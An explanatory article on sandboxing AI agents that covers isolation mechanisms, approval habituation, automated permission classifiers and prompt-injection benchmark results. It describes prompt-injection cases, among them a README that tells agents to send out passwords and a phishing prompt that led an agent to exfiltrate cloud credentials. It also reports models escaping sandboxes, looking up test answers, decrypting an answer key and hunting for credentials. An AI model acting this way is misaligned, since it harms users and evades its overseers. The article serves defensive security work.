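# Sandboxing autonomous AI agents for safety and data privacy, and how it differs from concurrency control

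## What does it mean to run an autonomous agent in a sandbox?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until it finishes the task. Agents write and test software, search the web, fill in spreadsheets and answer email, and some work without a person approving each step. Sandboxing means running an agent inside an environment that limits what it can read, change and contact. A sandbox limits the harm an agent can do when it makes a mistake, follows an attacker's instructions or does something nobody asked for, but it does not change how capable or well behaved the agent is.

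The term "sandbox" is older than AI agents. NIST's *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes a definition that dates back to a March 2000 bulletin. Its example is the Java applet, a small program that a web page could run inside the visitor's browser. A sandboxed applet usually had little or no access to files or the network, which was tolerable for a program that drew a chart or ran a simple game. A coding agent can't work under those limits because it has to edit files and often download things. An agent's sandbox therefore has to allow a good deal of access, and much of the difficulty is deciding what to allow.

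A later definition in the same entry fits agents better. It describes a sandbox as a "restricted, controlled execution environment" that prevents software from accessing any resource it isn't authorized to use. The limits also have to be enforced by something the agent can't control, since otherwise the agent could switch them off.

### One pass of the agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on the user's own machine. Suppose the user asks it to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the text file that introduces a codebase. One pass goes like this:

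1. Codex assembles a prompt. It contains general instructions, a list of the tools available, a note on which folders Codex may write to, the current folder and, at the end, the user's request.
2. Codex sends the prompt over the network to the server where the model runs.
3. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request that the software around the model carries out. Here the model requests the command `cat README.md`, which prints the contents of the file.
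4. Codex runs the command on the user's machine and captures the output.
5. Codex adds the request and its output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole thing back to the model.

The loop stops when the model returns an ordinary message instead of a tool call. A single user request can take hundreds of tool calls.

Conventional software does all of this except generate the text in step 3. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness. The model only produces text. The harness opens files and starts programs in response to that text, or refuses to.

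Sandboxing is possible because an agent's model only requests actions, and other software carries them out. Operating systems have relied on the same separation for decades. When a text editor opens a letter, it must request the file from the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can deny the request. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) applies this comparison to agents. The model corresponds to an untrusted user, the tools to the requests that programs make of a kernel, and the harness to the kernel, so the harness should check each request before granting it.

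The comparison also shows why written instructions are a poor substitute for a sandbox. Many agents carry security rules in their prompts, but Pirch and colleagues point out that only the language model applies those rules, so text that arrives later can override them. The note about writable folders in Codex's prompt is useful to the model, but if the model requests a write to another folder, something else has to block the write.

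### What goes inside the sandbox

At a minimum, the sandbox surrounds step 4, which covers the commands the model requests and any programs those commands start. The machine that runs the sandbox is called the host. For a coding agent, the host might be a developer's laptop, with her photos, saved passwords and a browser logged in to her bank.

The model usually runs on the provider's servers, where a sandbox on the laptop has no effect. Codex lets its user change the address to which it sends prompts, so the model could run on a different server. This matters for privacy because whatever the agent reads becomes part of the prompt and is sent to whoever runs the model. Codex also sends the earlier conversation again on every pass, so a file that the agent opened early in a long task may be sent many times.

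The agent's loop can run inside or outside the sandbox. Anthropic's engineering article *How we contain Claude across products* describes trying both with Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. The first version ran the entire loop inside a virtual machine, a software imitation of a complete computer with its own kernel and files. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork was useless and couldn't help the user with the error, because the loop was inside it. Anthropic then moved the loop to the host and left only code execution in the virtual machine.

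Anthropic, assessing its own product, says the change reduced security only slightly, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses the executed code can reach. But the article also gives a reason for caution. In the first version, no process outside the virtual machine could grant an exception. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has such a process, and a persuasive malicious prompt or a tired user's click can get it to run a command outside the sandbox.

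All software with this kind of authority is part of the trusted computing base. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry defines this as the totality of a system's protection mechanisms, including hardware and firmware, that enforce a security policy. If an agent can reach the internet only through a filtering program, that program is part of the trusted computing base, and a bug in it can let data out even if everything else works. The language model should not be part of this base, because the sandbox boundary should hold no matter what text the model produces.

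A sandboxed agent can therefore be less restricted than the term suggests. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only the tool that runs shell commands. Other tools, such as those that users connect through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for attaching outside services to an agent), have to provide their own protection. An agent that can't delete files through its shell might still be able to empty a database through one of these tools.

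### How autonomous is "fully autonomous"?

With per-action approval, the harness keeps an agent in check by pausing before a command until a person approves it. In fully autonomous execution, the agent runs without anyone approving its individual actions. The same agent can work either way. Zhou and colleagues call the level of autonomy a "configurable parameter of the harness" and give the example of Claude Code, whose modes range from requiring approval for every tool call to requiring none.

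Other writers use "fully autonomous" differently, and it is easy to mistake the difference in wording for a difference of opinion. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, grade systems by how much of the program's course the model determines:

| What the model determines | Name of the level | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the program's course | Simple processor | The human |
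| Which branch the program takes | Router | The human sets how functions work, the system when they run |
| Which tool runs, and with what inputs | Tool call | The human sets what the functions are, the system how they run |
| Whether to continue, and with which step | Multi-step agent | The human sets which functions exist, the system which to use, when and how |
| New code, which it writes and runs | Fully autonomous agent | The system |

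A coding agent that writes and runs a short test script is fully autonomous according to the last row of this table, even if a person approved the command. The paper's introduction describes this level more narrowly, as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints". Under that description, a strict sandbox might put the same agent one level lower.

The ambiguity bears on the paper's main argument. Mitchell and colleagues reason that at the four lower levels developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for instance, block communication with third parties. An agent that writes new code can create breaches that no developer foresaw. That is a good argument against relying on a fixed set of safe functions. It is weaker against a limit enforced beneath the code, since a kernel that blocks all network connections also blocks them for a script nobody anticipated. Mitchell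 and colleagues want humans to keep some control at all times, and a sandbox provides some, but only over what it limits.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade autonomy by the user's role instead: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver steps in when the agent meets an obstacle it can't resolve or wants to do something consequential. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. The observer level is closer to the sense of autonomy that matters for sandboxing, but it is stricter, because a person can let an agent run without approvals and still interrupt it with new instructions.

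Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which is roughly what an agent is able to do. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator can run all day without supervision, so it has high autonomy but very little agency. Approval prompts limit an agent's autonomy, while a sandbox limits its agency and so can make high autonomy tolerable. Feng and colleagues think the risks of an agent with only an observer outweigh the benefits in most cases, but that careful development may be justified in a closed environment where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world.

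Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, use "fully autonomous" in a much more ambitious sense, for AI that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of autonomy scales, observes that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Agents that simply run without approvals are already in operation. For example, Anthropic publishes a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can run unattended.

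### Five limits

You can think of an agent's sandbox as five separate limits on what the agent can read, what it can write, what it can contact, which credentials it can use and how much computing power it can consume. Knowing how one limit is set doesn't let you infer much about the others.

In practice, an agent often needs different permissions for reading and writing. A coding agent, for example, may need to read system libraries that it has no reason to change. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code allows reading, limits writing to the project folder, and blocks network access unless the user permits it. Claude Cowork offers three settings for a folder: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. The last is a sensible choice for someone who wants help with tax documents that aren't backed up.

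A sandbox limits an agent's contact with the outside by restricting egress, the network traffic that leaves the sandbox. It usually does this with an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations, and blocks traffic to all others. For example, a coding agent might be able to reach only the site from which it downloads software packages.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let their holder act on a service. They need their own limits because an agent can use them to do damage beyond the machine it runs on. An agent with the key to a company's cloud account can delete servers in another country without altering a file on the laptop. According to Pirch and colleagues, OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, needs local files, third-party plugins, keys for the language model and logins for the user's accounts before it can do its job. Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials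 in the host's password store and gives the virtual machine a weaker token for each session, which can be revoked without affecting the user's login.

The limit on computing covers processor time, memory and disk space. For agents it also covers money, because each pass through the loop costs money. Zhou and colleagues describe harnesses that cap the number of steps, the cost of each step and the running time. Without a cap, an agent that misreads an error message can retry the same command indefinitely.

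The first four limits have the most influence on the blast radius, which is the maximum damage an agent could do with its access. An agent that can only read a customer database might leak it, while one that can also write to it might leak it and then wipe it. Anthropic divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. It writes that better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, while the possible damage keeps growing with agents' access. Anthropic says that a year before the article, it would have rejected the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that access is now routine there.

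In software development, "sandbox" can also mean a copy of a production system in which people can try out changes. For example, a payment company may offer programmers a sandbox where purchases go through but no money moves. Working in a copy protects the real system, but the copy may not restrict what an agent can do. An agent in it could have an open internet connection and an administrator's password. A security sandbox restricts the agent but can still give it access to original files. When Claude Cowork opens a folder with write access, it edits the user's actual documents, and the virtual machine does not protect them from a bad edit.

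"Isolation" is also ambiguous, since in databases it means that tasks running at the same time do not see or interfere with each other's unfinished work. Two agents can each run in a secure sandbox and still overwrite each other's changes to a shared file, which is a concurrency control problem.

### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic sorts the security risks of agents by their origin: the user, the model or an outside attacker.

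A user can do harm through malice or carelessness. Someone might tell the agent to get around a check they find annoying, or to run a destructive command they don't understand.

Model misbehaviour means a harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic reports that its own models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and worked out which benchmark they were taking to decrypt its answer key. A model can do these things without intending harm. Anthropic writes that better models make fewer obvious errors but are also better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

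An outside attacker's typical method is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent will read. Suppose a developer asks an agent to summarise a project she has just downloaded, and its README contains an instruction for AI assistants to send the user's passwords to a certain web address. That instruction enters the prompt along with the developer's request, and the model may follow it. Pirch and colleagues examined four OpenClaw-type agents and found that all four mix trusted and untrusted text in this way. Attackers also use malicious add-ons. Pirch and colleagues note that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of them for such agents in February 2026. The harness is also open to conventional attacks, like any other program.

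Real cases will often involve more than one of these. The poisoned README does harm only if an attacker writes it, a user downloads it and a model follows its instructions. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), also attributes the danger to a combination of factors. Autonomy, access to tools and operational privileges together make prompt injection, unintended behaviour and data theft possible. A limit on the environment works without anyone first having to identify who is to blame. Anthropic gives the example of credentials. If a password never enters the sandbox, nothing inside can send it out, whether the attempt started with a careless user, an inventive model or a thief.

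## Why limit what an agent can do instead of approving its actions or trusting the model?

Approval prompts and better models make an agent less likely to do something harmful. A sandbox limits the damage the agent can do, so it still helps when both the person and the model fail to catch a harmful action.

Suppose an unattended agent has a 1% chance each month of causing a disaster that, with its current access, would cost $10 million. The expected loss is 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 a month. If the company moves the agent into a sandbox where the worst outcome is $1,000 of lost work, the expected loss drops to $10 a month. To get the same result from better behaviour alone, the company would have to cut the monthly chance of disaster from 1% to one in a million. Confirming with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that would take about three million months without a disaster,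 whereas an engineer can test a sandbox's network block in an afternoon.

These numbers are invented, and real sandboxes have bugs, but the argument holds even if the sandbox is imperfect. If the boundary failed in one disaster out of a hundred, the expected loss would be about $1,000 a month, a hundredth of the original figure. The argument does depend on having some reason to think that approval and training can't make a disaster unlikely enough by themselves.

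### Approval and habituation

Requiring a person's approval before an agent acts is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because people nearly always agree. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Code users accepted about 93% of permission prompts. A later Anthropic article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

Most of the commands a coding agent proposes are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. A more useful measure is how often they notice a dangerous command. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session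 and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Habituation would produce this kind of decline. Someone who has clicked "approve" fifty times without harm learns that reading the prompt is pointless. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns about the same habit. The experiment probably overstates the problem, though, because the testers weren't working on their own projects. They had less to lose than a developer whose database is at stake, and they may have got bored faster. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it was comparing the testers with its own automated alternative.

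Even a person who reads carefully can't always tell from the command alone what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which usually deletes the products of an earlier build and builds the program again. What `clean` deletes depends on a project file called the Makefile. In one of the paper's two example projects, it deletes only the build folder, but in the other it deletes the source code and the entire version history.

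Approval is still reasonable when the user has the expertise to judge the action. Claude Code's typical user is a developer who can read shell commands and knows which ones destroy files. Anthropic contrasts this with an office worker who has to approve or reject `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file ending in ".tmp" in a folder and its subfolders. Studying the command for longer wouldn't help the office worker decide.

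People also judge better when the question deserves thought. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of those plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends that an agent pause for approval before critical or irreversible actions, such as a financial transaction or a write to a production database. Anthropic criticizes routine prompts but still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

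A sandbox makes this sort of occasional approval practical. When Anthropic added an operating-system sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84% because the agent no longer had to ask about commands that stayed within the limits. That figure measures interruptions, not harm prevented, but a developer who gets fewer prompts can give each one more attention. NVIDIA similarly wants approval to be a rare fallback for cases the limits weren't designed for.

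### Better models and automated reviewers

Developers can also train a model to ignore malicious instructions and stay within its task. Anthropic reports that on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. When attackers could adapt over 100 attempts, they succeeded about 5–6% of the time.

Later models have continued to improve. On another Gray Swan benchmark, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives these results:

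| Model | Success on one attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | not given | 20.0% |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) described the next model as even more resistant, and much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse.

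A single attack success rate can be misleading, because the rate depends heavily on where the agent works. VentureBeat reported that adaptive attacks on Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with additional safeguards. In a web browser, the rate before safeguards was about 31%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no browser attacks succeeded against Opus 5 with safeguards across 129 scenarios. It also notes OpenAI's view that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

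A second model can check the agent's actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that answers permission prompts in the user's place. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and removes tool outputs so that a malicious web page can't influence the classifier. A quick first check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one reasons about whether the user authorised them.

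This classifier blocks about 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes further than the user allowed. It blocks only about 0.4% of harmless actions. In the experiment with the paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, so it is probably a better reviewer than most users.

However, the 83% comes from just 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on harder cases, using requests that were deliberately vague about which files or systems the agent could touch. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. One reason is that 36.8% of all the actions in the test were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. The paper doesn't claim to refute Anthropic's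 figure, since its workload was chosen to be unusually difficult.

The most impressive result for model-level defences comes from Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned to attack its newer models with auto mode on. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. Willison (2026), an independent developer who had predicted a coding-agent security disaster, wrote that he would love to be proved wrong but wanted more independent confirmation.

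His caution is reasonable because the 720 attempts were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are not independent. Zero successes in 72 separate scenarios would only rule out a success rate above about 4%, whereas zero in 720 independent attempts would rule out a rate above about 0.4%.

The attackers had also tuned their attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, rather than the models in the test. According to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), Anthropic itself warns customers in its documentation for hosted agents that model behaviour is not a security control.

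### Small miss rates over many actions

An unattended agent soon performs thousands of actions. If each action independently has a probability p of causing harm, the chance that at least one of n actions causes harm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of harm per action | 100 actions | 1,000 actions | 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
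| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A published miss rate has to be multiplied by how often the agent attempts a harmful action before it can be used in this table. Anthropic's classifier misses 17% of overeager actions. If the agent attempts one in every 1,000 actions, the chance of harm per action is 0.017%, and the chance of at least one miss over 10,000 actions is about 82%. If it attempts one in every 100,000 actions, the chance over 10,000 actions is about 1.7%. Anyone who wants to argue that an unattended agent is safe enough without limits needs a good estimate of how often it attempts such actions.

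The assumption that attempts are independent often fails. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on the older Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts were independent, the last two rates would have been about 38% and 99%. For Opus 4.7, the success rate after 100 attempts was 5–6%, compared with about 9.5% if attempts were independent. This is probably because attacks succeed easily in some scenarios and almost never in others.

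This is only partly reassuring, because dependence between failures doesn't change their average number, n × p. It makes them cluster, so that many runs have none and a few have several. An attacker who finds a prompt that works can also reuse it on other people.

Stacking one model-based defence on another also adds less protection when both tend to fail on the same attacks. If a model follows 0.1% of attacks and a classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions, the combined failure rate is 0.017% only if their mistakes are unrelated. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A request that appears to have the user's consent could easily mislead both the model and the classifier.

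### The phishing test

In February 2026, Anthropic ran an internal exercise that produced this failure. A researcher sent an employee an email that looked like ordinary collaboration, asking them to run a prompt in Claude Code. Most of the prompt was routine setup, but one step told the agent to read the file that holds the user's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. Anthropic then tried the same prompt 25 times, and the agent sent out the credentials 24 times.

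The 24 out of 25 result comes from one well-made prompt, so it doesn't estimate how often phishing works. The defences failed because they compared the agent's actions with the user's wishes, and here the instruction came from the user. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing.

The theft required access to the credentials file and a connection to the attacker's address. A file limit blocks that access and a network limit blocks that connection, regardless of who requested the action. Anthropic concludes that only limits of this kind could have stopped the theft.

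That conclusion may be slightly too strong now. By August 2026, Anthropic had added to auto mode a category of actions that the classifier should refuse even when the user requests them, including sending secrets outside. That rule might catch this prompt, but a model still has to recognise the action as a leak, and the earlier version of the classifier missed 5.7% of synthetic attempts to send data out.

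### The case against relying on limits

Limits on access are blunt because an agent that uploads code to a website can use the same connection to upload a bug fix or a stolen password. Removing the connection prevents both, but then the agent can't do its job. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the host breaks the isolation.

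In one incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of containers on a computing cluster) during a long session. It also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. An agent that manages a cluster needs permission to stop processes there, and a network allowlist that included the cluster would have let these commands through. Auto mode's classifier blocked them.

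So somebody, or some other model, has to judge how an agent uses the access it has. Limits are still needed alongside that judgement, and they can be more selective than a complete block. In a commentary for SC Media, Ziv Karliner, who runs the firm Pillar Security, describes an agent that reconciles invoices. It may read financial records and propose corrections, but should need separate authorisation to change a supplier's bank details or make a payment. A company can enforce that by giving the agent a credential that doesn't work for payments.

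A sandbox can even improve a reviewer's judgement. Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs each command in a sandbox with the network off, records what the command did and passes a short report to a reviewing model. If the reviewer objects, Caper restores the earlier state. On 682 test tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8–21.2% for six existing systems. The method solves the Makefile problem because the reviewer learns what the command deleted. Caper can't undo anything that has left the sandbox, so the network has to stay off.

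### What a sandbox adds for each source of harm

Approval is close to useless when the harm comes from the user, because the same person requests and approves the action. The model may refuse, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested. A sandbox protects against careless users by default, but it protects against determined ones only if someone else controls the settings. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, so some users will probably remove a limit they find inconvenient. NVIDIA recommends company-wide blocks that individual users can't override.

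A sandbox restricts a misbehaving model even when it tries something nobody thought to prohibit. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching settings files for other credentials. That search finds nothing if the sandbox contains only the current task's credential. Newer models seem less likely to seek unauthorized access. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that use of off-limits resources in deliberately weakened sandboxes fell from 39% of scenarios with Mythos 5 to 3.1% with Mythos 5.2.

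A sandbox limits what an outside attacker can gain from a successful prompt injection. The attacker can keep trying new wording until the model complies, but the model can only use the files, credentials and connections available to it. Even after the model complies, the attacker still needs a flaw in the sandbox or a harmful action that its rules permit.

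## How does a sandbox enforce its limits?

To open a file or send data over a network, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. A sandbox makes the kernel refuse some of these calls, or sends them to a separate kernel that has access to much less.

### Two requests on their way to the kernel

Suppose an agent follows malicious instructions in a README and asks to run two commands. The first, `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, prints the file that holds the user's Amazon cloud keys. The second uses the program `curl` to upload the keys to an attacker's server.

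Opening the file takes five steps:

1. The harness starts a shell, and the shell starts `cat`. On Linux, `cat` inherits the sandbox restrictions that the harness placed on the shell.
2. `cat` makes the system call for opening a file. As rahalkar.dev's *Seccomp-BPF* (2026) explains, a program can't run the kernel's code directly, so the call switches the processor into a privileged mode and the kernel takes over. `cat` doesn't hand over the filename itself. It passes a pointer, which is the place in its own memory where the name begins.
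3. The kernel looks up the name among the files that this process can see.
4. The kernel checks whether the process has permission to read the file.
5. The kernel returns a number called a file descriptor, which `cat` uses to read the contents.

A sandbox can block the system call at step 2, make the file invisible at step 3 or add a stricter rule at step 4. Without a sandbox, all the steps usually succeed, because the agent runs under the user's account, which has permission to read her keys.

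The upload follows a similar path. `curl` looks up the numeric address of the attacker's server, requests a socket (one end of a network connection) from the kernel, and then requests a connection from that socket to the address. The kernel can refuse either request, or it can put the process on a network with no outside connection. The data also has to leave the machine, so a firewall or proxy further along can block it too. A proxy makes connections for other programs and can check each one first.

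### Restrictions on an ordinary process

The lightest sandboxes run the command as an ordinary process on the host. On Linux, seccomp can restrict that process by attaching a filter, which the kernel runs before acting on each system call. The filter receives the call's number and arguments, but it can't follow a pointer, so it can't read the filename when a program opens a file. It can block every attempt to open a file, which would cripple almost any program, but it can't block only attempts to open the credentials file. `curl` passes the attacker's address by pointer too, so the filter can't single out that connection either.

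This restriction prevents a known attack that uses threads, which are tasks within a program that share the same memory. If a filter read the filename from that memory, one thread could pass a harmless name and another could replace it after the filter had accepted it but before the kernel used it. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, system call filtering by itself "isn't a sandbox", but it gives sandbox developers a way to reduce how much of the kernel a program can reach. Blocking a system call that a program never needs prevents the program from triggering any bugs in that part of the kernel.

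Landlock, another Linux mechanism, can block access to the credentials file specifically. It works at step 4, after the kernel has found the actual file, so changing the name in memory does not bypass it. A harness can use it to allow reading only in the project folder and the system libraries. Landlock's rules add to the system's existing access controls, and any process can apply them to itself without administrator rights (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*). This suits a coding agent on a developer's laptop, where the harness often lacks those rights.

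Landlock controls network access less precisely. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) uses it to restrict TCP connections by port number, but nearly all encrypted websites use port 443. A rule that lets the agent download packages through that port also lets it contact the attacker's server. Landlock also doesn't cover UDP, which carries most address lookups, or ICMP, which network tools use for diagnostics.

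Wang and Zheng's sandbox, Sandlock, fills these gaps with a supervisor, a program outside the sandbox that decides individual cases. Seccomp can pause a system call and notify the supervisor. The supervisor copies the destination address, checks the copy against an allowlist and uses the copy to make the connection itself, so a second thread can't swap the address after the check. Sandlock refuses any operation it can't check without allowing such a swap.

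Sandlock can also report the text of each command to the harness, but Wang and Zheng treat the text only as a warning sign, because a rule that matches the word "curl" fails if someone renames the program.

On macOS, the kernel enforces Seatbelt's rules for file and network access. On Linux, bubblewrap starts a process with its own restricted view of the system, using some of the same kernel features as a container. All these tools rely on the host's kernel to enforce their rules. Wang and Zheng do not intend Sandlock to stop attacks that exploit kernel vulnerabilities.

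### Containers

A container combines two Linux features. Namespaces give a group of processes its own view of the files, the network, the user accounts and the list of running programs. Control groups, or cgroups, cap the processor time and memory that the group can use.

In a container, `cat ~/.aws/credentials` typically fails at step 3 because the container has its own file system, and the user's keys aren't in it. The upload fails if the container's network has no route to the outside. If the agent needs the internet, the operator has to provide a route and filter it.

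Wang and Zheng concede that cgroups are also stronger than Sandlock against a program that tries to exhaust the kernel's memory through unusual system calls. Sandlock counts memory by watching the system calls that request it.

A container's weakness is that its processes still make system calls to the host's kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a paper on running agents in small virtual machines, notes that a kernel bug affecting one container affects all of them. An agent that exploits such a bug could take control of the kernel and, with it, every other container and the host's files. The operator can also remove the protection by accident. If she mounts her home folder, making it available in the container, the agent can see the credentials file again.

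### A second kernel in software

gVisor's *Security Model* gives the project's purpose as additional defence against untrusted programs that exploit kernel bugs. gVisor puts another kernel between the program and the host's kernel. This inner kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program on the host and carries out the system calls that the sandboxed program makes.

When `cat` tries to open a file, the call goes to the Sentry. According to gVisor, the Sentry never passes the program's calls through to the host and can't open host files directly. It has to request any file outside the sandbox from a separate helper process, the Gofer. The Gofer sometimes returns a file descriptor for the host's copy, according to gVisor's *Resource Model*. `cat` can't open the credentials file unless the operator has made it available.

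The Sentry makes some host system calls, but the sandboxed program doesn't choose them. A malicious program would usually have to exploit the Sentry and then a flaw in the Gofer or in the small part of the host's kernel that the Sentry can use. gVisor doesn't rule out side channels, which reveal information indirectly, for example through how long an operation takes. They are a particular concern when several sandboxes share memory.

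### Virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel, the guest kernel, and runs on a hypervisor, software that divides one physical machine among several virtual ones. The guest kernel handles the whole request to open the credentials file, and it finds only what is on its virtual disk and in any mounted folders. To make a connection, the guest kernel passes data to a virtual network card. Software on the host receives the data and can refuse to send it on.

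An agent that takes full control of the guest kernel still controls only the virtual machine. To reach the host, it must exploit a bug in the hypervisor or in the software that imitates the disk, network card and other devices. A microVM reduces that risk by imitating very few devices. *Tracekit Box* uses Firecracker, a microVM system built for short-lived cloud programs, because it is small and starts fast enough to give each job its own machine. Firecracker also provides a direct channel between guest and host, so the host can offer the agent a few chosen services without giving it a general network connection.

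### WebAssembly

With WebAssembly, a developer instead compiles a program into instructions for an imaginary machine, and a program called a runtime carries them out. These instructions include no way to make a system call. The program can only use functions that the runtime supplies, so if none of them opens files outside the project folder, the program can't request access to those files.

IronClaw, a security-focused agent in the OpenClaw family, runs some of its tools in WebAssembly. Pirch and colleagues report that these tools can reach only the workspace and an allowlist of web addresses. The protection doesn't extend to tools that IronClaw calls through an MCP server. WebAssembly can't run the ordinary `cat` and `curl` programs on a developer's machine, because it runs only software compiled for it. It suits small tools better than a general-purpose coding agent.

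### How the mechanisms compare

*SideKernel* (2026), a paper on a macOS sandbox for coding agents, classifies these mechanisms by whether the boundary lies in a kernel shared with the host, in a language runtime, or between separate kernels. gVisor resembles the last group, since gVisor's own description likens its two-kernel design to a virtual machine, but its inner kernel is an ordinary program on the host.

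| Mechanism | What it hides or blocks | What it leaves exposed | What must work correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| seccomp | Chosen system calls | Any file or address within reach of the remaining calls | Host kernel |
| Landlock | Files outside permitted folders; TCP ports not on the list | Every server on a permitted port; most of the host kernel | Host kernel |
| Seatbelt, bubblewrap | Files and networks outside the configured view | Permitted files; much of the host kernel | Host kernel and the configuration |
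| Container | The host's files, processes and network | Mounted folders; much of the host kernel | Host kernel and container software |
| gVisor | Most of the host kernel, as well as what a container hides | Mounted folders; the Sentry, the Gofer and the host calls they make | Sentry, Gofer and host kernel |
| MicroVM or full virtual machine | The host's kernel, files and processes | Mounted folders; virtual devices; channels to the host | Hypervisor, device software and processor |
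| WebAssembly runtime | All system calls | The functions that the runtime supplies | Runtime and host kernel |

A boundary that is hard to break can still let too much through. A virtual machine with the user's home folder mounted gives the agent the cloud keys in `~/.aws`, whereas a simple Landlock rule that leaves out that folder does not. Sandboxes often combine mechanisms, such as a container with a seccomp filter.

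### Why the check must be outside the agent

In computer security, the component that makes these decisions is called a reference monitor, which Anderson described in 1972. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) gives the standard assumptions about it: nobody can tamper with it, every relevant action goes through it, and people can review it.

Many agents fail the first condition. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they studied check file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming messages and web pages. An attacker who takes over that process can skip the check. The attacker may not even need to take it over. If a malicious add-on can change the list of folders where the system looks for programs, a request to run a trusted tool may start the attacker's replacement instead.

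NVIDIA makes a similar argument for enforcing limits outside the agent's process. The guardrails built into coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor are useful, but they run inside the agent. If the kernel enforces a rule from outside the process, the process can't remove the rule by changing its own code.

Saltzer and Schroeder called the second condition complete mediation in 1975. If the harness's file-reading tool blocks access to the credentials file, the agent can run `cat` instead. If the harness also blocks `cat`, the agent can read the file with a short Python script or install a package whose setup script reads it. A Landlock rule covers all these routes because each ends in a request to the same kernel.

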